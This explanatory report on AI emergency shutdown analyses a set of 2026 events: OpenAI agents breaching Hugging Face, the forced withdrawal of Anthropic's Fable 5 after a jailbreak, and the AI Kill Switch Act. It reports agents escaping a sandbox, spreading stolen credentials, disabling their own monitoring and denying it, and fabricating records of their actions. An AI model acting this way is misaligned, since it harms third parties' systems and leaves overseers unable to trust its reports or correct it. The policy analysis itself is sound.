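OpenAI says its current monitors would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. However, the company had already used what it learned from the incident to make the monitors better at recognising that kind of behaviour, so the result is weaker evidence of how they would perform in a different kind of emergency. A page also would not have guaranteed a halt, as the decision on 27 June illustrates.

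### Automatic and human triggers

An automatic trigger acts sooner but stops harmless work whenever the monitor raises a false alarm. Suppose p is the probability that an alert is genuine, D is the harm an agent would do while people check the alert, and F is the harm from a needless halt. If people always reach the right answer, checking first has an expected harm of p × D, because the agent keeps working during the check. Halting first has an expected harm of (1 − p) × F. If one alert in ten is genuine, halting first is better whenever D is more than nine times F.

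F can be small in a test because responders can resume a paused run, so a false alarm may do little more than leave computers idle and delay a result. But D can be large. On 11 July the agents posted Hugging Face credentials to their message board 26 minutes after first extracting data from one of its servers. They went from running code on a single server to having administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours. A half-hour check would have been quick enough to prevent most of that spread, but too slow to stop the agents from sharing the first credentials.

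The trade-off is different for a public model, because a needless halt could interrupt thousands of customers, some of whom may have no substitute ready. It makes more sense to suspend a single account or tool automatically and leave a general shutdown to people, unless the danger is extreme. OpenAI has already used a milder form of automatic suspension for long internal sessions. The monitor pauses the session, and the user can continue if the alarm was false.

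The calculation also overstates the benefit of the human check, because people make mistakes. Responders who receive nine false alarms for every real one may start to dismiss them. If they dismiss a real one, D includes everything that happens until somebody raises the alarm again. In this case, OpenAI took more than three weeks after the June alert to call a halt. An automatic pause followed by a human decision about restarting would limit both problems, at least in tests, although staff under pressure to finish a run might restart it too readily.

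A shutdown trigger doesn't help if the monitor misses the danger. Anthropic tested its own monitoring with 40 simulated attacks, each repeated ten times. Axios reported that the monitor missed 20 of the attacks all ten times and caught only eight every time. OpenAI's agents had also tried to tamper with the evidence. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7 per cent of the agents' transcripts contained fabricated records of their actions, although only in small-scale experiments. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs its monitors use.

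On 20 October OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). One of the agents then falsely denied it. OpenAI thought that this might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. An agent that can change the monitoring can block the alert, and then neither a person nor an automatic system will stop it. The monitoring that triggers a shutdown therefore needs the same protection from the agent as the shutdown switch.

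### What developers have promised

OpenAI's procedure for halting a running model is unusual because most developers' commitments concern models that are still in development or awaiting release. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the voluntary *Frontier AI Safety Commitments*. Each company promised to set its own thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the model's risks below them.

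The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two main levels of dangerous capability. OpenAI will not deploy a model that reaches the "High" level until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* similarly requires a model with certain dangerous capabilities to pass an internal safety review before release. It also discusses the possibility of a misaligned model interfering with its operators' ability to shut it down, but it mainly sets conditions for going ahead.

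Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once went further, committing the company to pause the training of powerful models if their capabilities outran its ability to control them. The company dropped this commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Part of its argument concerned what would happen if one developer paused while others carried on. That is a serious objection to a long pause in development, but a much weaker one to halting a particular agent that is breaking into somebody's servers, because halting it might delay the company by only a few hours.

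Like Conitzer's safety valve, all these frameworks respond mainly to what a model can do, but an emergency stop has to respond to what the model is doing. Rules about release also did little to protect Hugging Face, because the model behind most of the attack was never going to be released. Casar asked OpenAI how it had classified the models involved and whether the required safeguards were in place before the test, and found no answer in its reply.

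### The partial pause of Astra

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Astra had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment while it strengthened its research systems and extended its monitoring. Its largest planned training run was still on hold, as were many other Astra workloads that did not yet meet the new security standard.

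This was the first time OpenAI had paused any part of its development over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The pause was substantive, since the company lost time and computing power, but it was also short and partial. OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September (Forlini, *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, 2026), less than four weeks after the announcement about its capabilities.

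Anthropic believed its own guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might call for such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that Anthropic had also found evidence that its models had breached real systems during tests.

Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI halted its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with access to the internet. This was a more direct example of an emergency stop than the company's pause in training, which is easy to mistake for one. OpenAI restored a more limited way of running code fairly quickly and then decided which work could resume. So the company can stop running models on a large scale when it chooses to, but in July it did so only after the attack was over.

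### Why the company holds the switch, and who watches it

The best argument for letting the developer control shutdown is that nobody else has the same information. OpenAI can read its models' reasoning, inspect their internal activity and find the machines they run on. It could also act at once, without first persuading a regulator or a court. An outsider would find even the evidence hard to analyze. Wijk and colleagues had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long. They had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which made mistakes.

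However, the leaders who dealt with the July outage did not appreciate the importance of the message board, even though one team had seen it in May and responders had seen it in June. Better internal rules may fix this failure of communication, but they can't remove OpenAI's conflict of interest. The company decides how serious an alert is and also bears the losses from stopping. Competition increases those losses, because a developer that halts its work may fall behind its rivals.

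In February, months before the break-in, safety experts accused OpenAI of breaking its own rules by failing to apply required safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the High level for cyber risk. OpenAI, which was interpreting a limit on its own conduct, replied that the safeguards were mandatory only if the model could also act independently over long periods, which it had not shown. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) pointed out that the agents in the July attack reportedly worked on their own for days, which would seem to meet that condition.

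OpenAI also set the terms on which outsiders could examine the incident. Wijk and colleagues spent six days on its premises and could study only the period from 26 June to 13 July. This left out the first message board in May, the later break-in at OpenAI itself, and how the company had investigated and responded. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they wrote that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. They also admitted that they worried a critical report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this worry had affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

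Casar called the company's answers insufficient and complained that it had not released the logs. A week later Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) brought up the restrictions on the outside review and reports that OpenAI's changes had made Astra harder to audit than earlier models. If Astra's written reasoning has become harder to audit, that is also a problem for the shutdown procedure, because the automated investigators rely partly on reading it.

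One response is to place outside evaluators inside the companies permanently. Perez records that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed this on 12 September and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, committed his company to it the same day. In October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. The company cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the evaluator to delay publication.

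Embedded evaluators can learn of a problem while it is still going on. A separate investigation comes later, and METR expects a full one to take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. An embedded evaluator who had heard about the message board in May or June could have told OpenAI's leaders what it meant, or questioned the decision to let the test run. But these agreements cover access and publication, and the company still decides whether to stop a model. If the on-call staff again advise that a run can continue, the evaluators can object and later publish their objection, but the agents may have reached another company's servers by then.

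## The forced withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026

A government can overrule a company that wants to keep its model running. The United States did so on 12 June 2026, when it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models released three days earlier.

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, an ability useful for both defending and attacking computer systems. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations for defensive work, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Fable 5, the public version, had classifiers (smaller AI systems that inspect requests and outputs) that diverted anything related to cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to a weaker model. The safety of the public release therefore depended heavily on how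 well the classifiers worked.

### Three days from release to withdrawal

Anthropic had told the government several times about the planned release and heard no objection, according to a source close to the company quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). But on the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon called administration officials to share a report describing how its researchers had got round Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

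Accounts of that Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early in the day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time, cited a "national security threat" without giving details, and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials the problem was limited and specific, not a full defeat of the safeguards. The models stayed up past the deadline. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

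The government could not shut down the models itself, so it relied on Anthropic to stop serving them. Anthropic obeyed the order despite thinking it mistaken. If a company had refused, officials would have had to go to court or turn to another company that helped run the models, such as a cloud provider.

### An export licence as an off-switch

The letter, from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required Anthropic to get an individual licence before exporting or transferring either model to any destination, or to any "foreign person" wherever located, until further notice. Lutnick did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

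The order was what lawyers call an "is informed" letter. Under the Export Administration Regulations, the Commerce Department can notify a single company, confidentially and in writing, that it needs a licence for a certain kind of transaction. The requirement takes effect at once, with no public consultation. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but it had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model, as Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* three days after the order.

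The regulations reach people inside the United States through the idea of a deemed export. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign national in California, the law treats this as a shipment to that person's home country. It is much less clear that letting somebody use a model releases any technology. Rozenshtein considers three things that the government might be trying to control:

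- The model weights are the clearest case, because they are the technology itself. But they never leave Anthropic's servers, so a control on them would affect some of the company's foreign employees and hardly any customers.
- Particular outputs, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might count as technology, since the regulations cover information needed to develop or use controlled items. That would justify a ban on all foreign access only if Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to block those outputs.
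- Access to the running model is what the order restricted, and it is the weakest case. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software over the internet. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend them to remote access, which would hardly have been necessary if they already applied.

Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible" before Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, which draws on the published text, is more sceptical. A user sends a prompt and receives an answer without seeing the weights or source code. The Commerce Department itself has treated cloud computing as a service that the regulations don't cover, and wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not the same as its release.

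The government could reply that access to a model can reveal some of what it has learned. In distillation, somebody sends a model a huge number of questions and trains a second model on the answers. Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese laboratories do this. The Harvard essay compares distillation to reconstructing ordinary software. An engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from the version that a computer runs, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes that version. If the possibility of reconstruction does not make sharing ordinary software a controlled release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make access to a model one.

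A court may eventually have to decide whether the order was lawful. In late June a customer, the start-up Legion LegalTech, sued the government over it, Lawfare reported. But a lawsuit takes far longer than an "is informed" letter, so even an unlawful order can work before a court rules on it. The government lifted the controls about a week after Legion filed its complaint, and by then Anthropic had lost about two and a half weeks of sales of its best models.

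### An order for foreigners that stopped everyone

CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* noted that the directive did not require a general shutdown. Americans could lawfully have kept using both models. But the order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality at login. Checking their location would not have been enough, because the order covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad. Anthropic could be sure of excluding all of them only by disabling the models for everyone.

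If the furniture maker's purchasing agent had run on Fable 5, it would have lost its model that Friday evening, even if the firm and all its staff were American. It could have switched to one of Anthropic's other models, which the order did not cover, if someone had programmed it to.

The scope had already widened before it reached Anthropic's login page:

| Stage | What it covered |
|---|---|
| The reported bypass | One technique for getting round Fable 5's safeguards |
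| The export rule that the Commerce Department cited | Military-intelligence uses and users in certain countries, including China and Russia |
| The order | Both models, and every foreign national or foreign organisation anywhere, including allies and Anthropic's own staff |
| The withdrawal | Both models, for every customer |

Only the last expansion was a technical accident. The government chose to extend a concern about hostile militaries to every other country, and a concern about Fable 5's safeguards to a second model that had fewer safeguards by design. Rozenshtein observed that barring foreign employees also risked keeping out some of the researchers who could have fixed the problem.

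The order was also too narrow in one respect. If Anthropic had been able to cut off only the users the order covered, an American criminal could have kept using the bypass while a hospital in Canada lost access. Export controls are poorly suited to domestic dangers, and would have done very little about the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July. Those agents ran on OpenAI's own computers, mostly with a model that no customer could use.

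An operator can carry out an order more precisely if the order uses distinctions the operator can already make. A developer can usually block an account, an organisation or a type of request within minutes, but checking nationality requires documents it may never have collected. When the government began to relax the controls, it switched to a list of named organisations, which Anthropic could apply without shutting out everyone else.

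### What the bypass showed

A jailbreak is a technique for getting round a model's safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one kind of behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a wide range. Both sides accepted that Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, but they disagreed about how much it mattered.

The government's case comes largely from David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, whose account Rozenshtein summarises. Sacks said that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both the government and Anthropic had demonstrated the jailbreak, and that it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". By his account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or pull the model, Anthropic refused, and the government reluctantly imposed the export control as a last resort. Officials quoted in Axios's *They screwed us* (2026) also complained about the company's attitude, saying it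 had failed to "honor" a recent executive order on AI and cybersecurity.

Anthropic answered the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said the jailbreak technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. According to Anthropic, this had turned up a small number of minor vulnerabilities that were already known and that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Nobody had shown it a jailbreak that had led to harm, it said. The company argued that if a finding like this were enough to recall a model, no leading developer could release anything new.

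*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which Anthropic published on 30 June, gave a fuller account than the first statement. It added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability, which is closer to Sacks's description. However, Anthropic had given the same task to eight other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all eight could produce the same demonstration.

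Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a great deal to gain from the result, but it did have some outside support. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had received Amazon's report from Anthropic, told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of line with the report. Moussouris said that the researchers had asked the kinds of questions defenders ordinarily ask, and that the model was meant to answer them.

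If the tests are right, withdrawing Fable 5 took very little away from attackers, who could have done the same things with a model that was still on sale. This is strong evidence against the claim that the demonstrated jailbreak was itself a weapon, but it does less to answer the worry that a filter that failed once may fail again on something worse. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because none surpassed the bar that Mythos had set. On that view, Fable 5 was dangerous because of the abilities its classifiers were meant to block, and the Amazon report mattered as a sign that people could get at them.

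Anthropic's reply depends on how it had set the classifiers. They blocked many requests that were probably harmless, so that a small failure would expose only harmless or borderline material. Anthropic said the Amazon technique had got into this safety margin without reaching the dangerous abilities beyond it. The design is sensible, and thousands of hours of testing before release had produced no universal jailbreak, but Anthropic also said that somebody would probably find one eventually. How long to leave such a model on the market is a judgment about risk, and the government never published the evidence or standard it used to make that judgment.

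The government's silence about its reasons is harder to excuse given its history with Anthropic. The Defense Department had been trying for months to have Anthropic designated a "supply chain risk", and its secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the order. This doesn't prove that the order was retaliation, but without published reasons, outsiders couldn't rule that out.

### How the models came back

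Lutnick's letter of 12 June told Anthropic to apply for licences but set no test for lifting the restriction, so the two sides negotiated one in daily talks. The talks produced their first result on 26 June, when Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. Fable 5 remained restricted, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

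The model with fewer safeguards returned first, which makes sense if the main concern was who would use it. The government could vet a few named organisations, whereas Fable 5 was open to anyone and had to rely on its classifiers.

By 30 June Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99 per cent of cases, though it also interrupted harmless coding work more often. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, examined both the old and the new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If the center thought this of the old safeguards too, its view is hard to reconcile with an emergency withdrawal. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic made Fable 5 available again worldwide on 1 July, while some Glasswing partners were still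 waiting for Mythos 5.

Anthropic had to offer more than a technical fix to get the controls relaxed. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported that Lutnick's letter of 26 June gave two grounds for relaxing them: "appropriate safeguards" were in place, and Anthropic had committed to working with the government on protocols, standards and releases. Anthropic promised officials early access to its most capable models, prompt reports of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. These promises may well be useful, but they concern future models and have little to do with whether Fable 5 was safe to switch back on. If nobody has set the conditions for resumption in advance, a government can ask for more than a repair, and a company losing money every day has a strong reason to agree.

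Perez nevertheless sees the staged return as a model for making reopening depend on evidence, which laws on stopping AI almost entirely neglect.

Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The scale has four criteria: how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attack then requires, and how easily others could find the technique. Going by Anthropic's description, the Amazon jailbreak would score low on the first two. It might score higher on the third, since it amounted to asking the model to look for flaws and fix them. Such a scale could give a government a threshold for ordering a shutdown that it can explain, but the companies writing the scale also make the products that would be shut down.

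Anthropic did not object to the government having the power to block a model. In its statement of 12 June, it asked for a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Days earlier, Amodei had written that officials should be able to block a model that posed unacceptable risks in light of an outside assessment, with protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The June order had none of these features. It was a confidential letter without reasons, and the company had no formal hearing beforehand. Rozenshtein, who is outside the company, similarly concludes that if the federal government wants to switch frontier models on and off, Congress has to write the standards and the procedure.

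### Federal authority since June

Ten days before the directive, President Trump signed Executive Order 14,409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models have cyber capabilities strong enough to make them "covered frontier models". Officials had 60 days to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Section 3(c) states that the section does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models.

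The president could not have created a licensing system by executive order alone, according to Just Security, a website on law and national security. That would have required an existing statute, which the order did not invoke, or a new one. But the disclaimer in section 3(c) limits only what the order itself authorises, and a later section preserves departments' existing legal powers. The Commerce Department could therefore issue its directive under export law without formally contradicting the president, even though the directive's effect was very close to what the order disclaims.

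On 26 June, at the government's request but without a directive, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. No statute compelled OpenAI to wait, and Perez traces the government's leverage to voluntary testing agreements.

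Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that after what had happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier, a request from the White House was voluntary in name only. OpenAI's private reasons can only be inferred, but an official had told Axios in June that anything at the level of Mythos or above would need to go through the administration, a requirement that can fairly be called a licence. Conner accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model for a time, but wants mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. Without these safeguards, an administration could hold back one company's model while clearing a favoured competitor's.

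The administration finished its voluntary framework in August but did not publish it. In October, Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (Lawfare, 2026) that outsiders still did not know which models it covered, who had access to the document, or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. A developer outside the arrangement would struggle to predict what might get its model stopped.

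On 29 September six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the White House Accord, a set of voluntary safety commitments. They agreed to internal controls, internal and external audits, and board oversight, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. The White House was considering making the commitments binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

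The Accord has no shutdown provision, so an auditor who found that a company's monitoring was poor, or that its staff ignored alerts, would have no power under it to halt a model. Officials who want to stop a model quickly can ask the company, as they did with GPT-5.6, or send another export-control letter, which is suitable only if the danger involves foreigners. The AI Kill Switch Act would give them a power designed for emergency shutdowns.

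## The AI Kill Switch Act and its rivals

Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The bill would require the largest AI companies to keep a working off-switch and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to use it. The Secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the department that protects computer networks and essential services. The text of the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) that Lieu's office published is dated 13 July, so its drafters knew about the forced withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June but not about OpenAI's agents.

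### Who would need a switch

The bill covers AI systems developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at US market prices for cloud computing. It applies to companies that operate such a system, offer it to others through a programming interface or hosted service, and, together with their affiliates, took in at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

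Both thresholds leave gaps. A start-up that begins selling its first model in January would fall outside the bill until the following year, however dangerous the model. Because the training cost depends on market prices, a model that would cost $150 million to train today could drop below the threshold if the price of computing halved. CISA would have to revise both definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year afterwards, so it could close such gaps. It could also extend the law to many more companies without another vote in Congress.

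Models with published weights are a harder case. A developer that only posts the weights for download is probably not offering a hosted service, and it couldn't switch off the copies anyway. A company that runs the model on its own servers and sells access would fall under the bill if it earned enough. Lieu seems to have had closed models in mind. In a CNBC interview that his office published as *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), he blamed "the advanced closed-weight models" for the recent hacking.

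A covered company would have to be able to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use, and shut the system down. A pattern of use could be a type of request, such as asking a model to find and exploit flaws in code. All four measures act on the model. If the furniture maker's purchasing agent ran on a covered model, the developer could stop sending it text, but the bill would not cover the program on the rented server, the supplier's website or the bank.

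In the op-ed *AI is already too powerful. We need a kill switch* (2026), Lieu describes the response as graduated, with a shutdown "only when nothing less will do". The bill's text is weaker, because it only requires CISA to consider making companies able to take the gentler measures it lists, including slowing the model, disabling one of its capabilities and moving dependent work to a backup or an earlier version. If CISA's rules left these out, companies would have no duty to build any option between suspending particular users and stopping all use.

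### What would count as an incident

The Secretary could give an order only after a "covered incident", which means that one of these things has happened outside red-teaming (adversarial testing in a controlled environment) or other structured testing:

- Somebody or something sabotages, or interferes with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
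- The system conceals a capability, an intention or an action from a monitor or a shutdown mechanism.
- People lose control of the system.

Loss of control means that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. The bill gives four examples: the system disobeys instructions when critical infrastructure or something else of high importance is at stake, changes its own operating rules or safety restrictions without authorisation, subverts a monitor or shutdown mechanism, or gains unauthorised access to its own weights.

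Only the clause on deaths and economic damage requires harm, so the government could act early, for instance when a model has disabled a monitor but done nothing else. The definition is also very broad. A purchasing agent that keeps ordering hinges is arguably pursuing a goal nobody intended, as was the agent in Lieu's op-ed that deleted a software company's production database in April. If either ran on a covered model, the main limit on the Secretary would be that an order must be proportionate.

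The definition is much less useful when someone misuses a system that follows instructions. If a criminal asks a model for help with a cyberattack and it complies, officials could argue that the developer never intended this. But a judge might not accept that a model doing what its user asked is out of control.

### From the order to the appeals court

Suppose an engineer at a covered company tells a model to shut down, and the model changes a setting so that the command fails. Nobody is hurt, but this counts as interference with a shutdown instruction, which the company must report within 15 days. Assume it calls the department at once.

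The Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, neither of whom has a veto, and determine that a covered incident has occurred. At noon the Secretary orders the company to stop the model for all users. The order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. It can require the company to use the four capabilities it must maintain, or to take other measures.

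The company must then, as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and telemetry (the data recorded about its operation), tell operators and users how the order affects them, and confirm to the Secretary that it has complied. The furniture maker may learn of the order only after its agent has stopped working. CISA verifies compliance through an audit, telemetry, an inspection of the company's premises or some other forensic review. The Secretary must also report to Congress on the incident and the order, but has no deadline.

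The company has until noon on Wednesday to petition the Secretary to reconsider the order, and the model stays off in the meantime. The Secretary has five days to decide, so the answer to a last-minute petition is due by noon on the following Monday. If the Secretary doesn't answer in time, the petition counts as refused. The company also has 60 days from the order to ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review it. It doesn't have to petition the Secretary first, and nothing in the bill stops it from asking the judges to suspend the order while they consider the case, which they have no deadline to decide.

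CISA could fine a company up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order and up to $2 million a day for other violations, such as having no working switch, but only after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. A company with the minimum revenue of $500 million a year takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the larger fine would soon ruin it. One that earns $7.3 billion a year from its models takes in $20 million a day and might pay the fine for a while rather than stop. The department could also refer the case to the Attorney General, who could sue in a federal district court, so if a company refused outright, the government would probably still have to go before a judge.

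Under the bill, a technical defect in a kill switch does not count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it, so a company whose switch failed in an emergency might pay no penalty.

### What the bill leaves out

The Secretary must determine that an incident has occurred, so strong evidence that one is imminent would not be enough. The Secretary could issue an early order if a model tried to hide from a monitor, but not if a terrorist planned to use a compliant model. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, praised the bill for letting the government act when a system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm", according to the sponsors' announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The bill uses the words "credible risk" only in the passage on the graded measures that CISA should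 consider for its rules, not in the emergency power.

An order also lasts until the Secretary withdraws it or a court sets it aside, and the Secretary never has to justify it again. The bill does not set out what a company must show to get its model back, so the company would have to negotiate, as Anthropic did in June.

Cloud and chip companies have no duties as suppliers. A cloud company that sells access to someone else's model might count as a covered company. One that only rents out the servers would not, even though it could cut them off if the developer refused to stop or had lost control of them.

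### June and July under the bill

The sponsors' announcement says that the bill "addresses the problems caused by these two recent incidents". The text only partly bears this out.

In June, Amazon's researchers found a way round Fable 5's safeguards in what looks like red-teaming, which the bill excludes. Nobody had reported deaths or damage from the technique, and the model had not resisted a shutdown or hidden anything from a monitor. Officials might have argued that a model is out of control when it shows how to exploit a flaw against its developer's wishes, but they would have needed a case from real use. On the public facts, the Secretary could not have ordered the withdrawal, and the government would have had to rely on export controls, which the bill leaves in place.

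The bill might have made a lawful order more precise than the June directive. It would require a covered company to be able to suspend a pattern of use, so officials with evidence of a real incident could have ordered Anthropic to block only the technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic would still have had to recognise the technique reliably, and it did not have a classifier for that until the end of June.

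It is less clear whether the bill would cover the July break-in, because the break-in began inside a test. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill excludes structured testing and describes covered systems as those offered to third parties. Most of the attacking agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had not released.

Neither obstacle is decisive. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so a government lawyer could argue that the test ended when the agents broke out of their sandbox and into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI's lawyers could reply that the agents were still working on the test they had been given, and that the bill does not define "other structured testing" or confine it to controlled environments. The unreleased model might also be covered. The bill mentions third parties only in its definition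 of a covered company, which OpenAI would meet because of its public models. The definition of a covered system depends on cost, so an expensive research model might qualify. Congress could settle both points by limiting the exclusion to what happens inside the test environment and stating that the bill covers unreleased models.

Even then, an order would probably have come too late. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff found agents using a message board. If the company had treated that as a covered incident, its report would have been due on 12 July, the day after the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. If the 15 days had started on 20 July, when OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents, the report would have been due on 4 August, six days after the company stopped the last version of the research model.

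The duty to keep a switch could have done more good than the power to order its use. The testing exclusion limits what counts as an incident, but not which systems need a switch. To be able to stop inference, a company has to know in advance where its models are running, and OpenAI did not know this.

### Proposals that send the government to court

California's legislature passed a shutdown requirement in 2024 in Senate Bill 1047, by the San Francisco state senator Scott Wiener. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used very large amounts of computation. Before training began, the developer would have had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant halting the training and every copy or derivative of the model under the developer's control. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to be able to cut off a customer's machines, which the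 federal bill does not require. No official could have ordered a shutdown directly, so the state's attorney general would have had to sue to get one.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September, objecting that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. The AI Kill Switch Act is open to the same objection, although CISA could change the Act's threshold. Wiener's next bill focused on publishing safety protocols and reporting serious incidents, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmaker Pushes AI Firms to Release Safety Policies* (2025). California lawmakers returned to shutdown requirements on 7 December 2026, when they introduced a package that includes emergency shutdown plans for unsafe AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026).

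Anthropic has drafted its own federal bill, a confidential text that Politico published on 16 October. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes its terms. The government could block a model's release or use only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent, and involved more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency or official could suspend a model.

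| | AI Kill Switch Act | SB 1047 | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could compel a stop | The Secretary of Homeland Security | A court, if the attorney general sued | A federal court, if the Commerce Department petitioned |
| Grounds | An incident that has occurred | A violation that had caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety | An imminent risk of catastrophe |
| What they could stop | A system that a covered company runs | Training, and models under the developer's control | A model's release or use |
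| Fate of other federal powers | Unchanged | Unchanged | No other agency could suspend a model |

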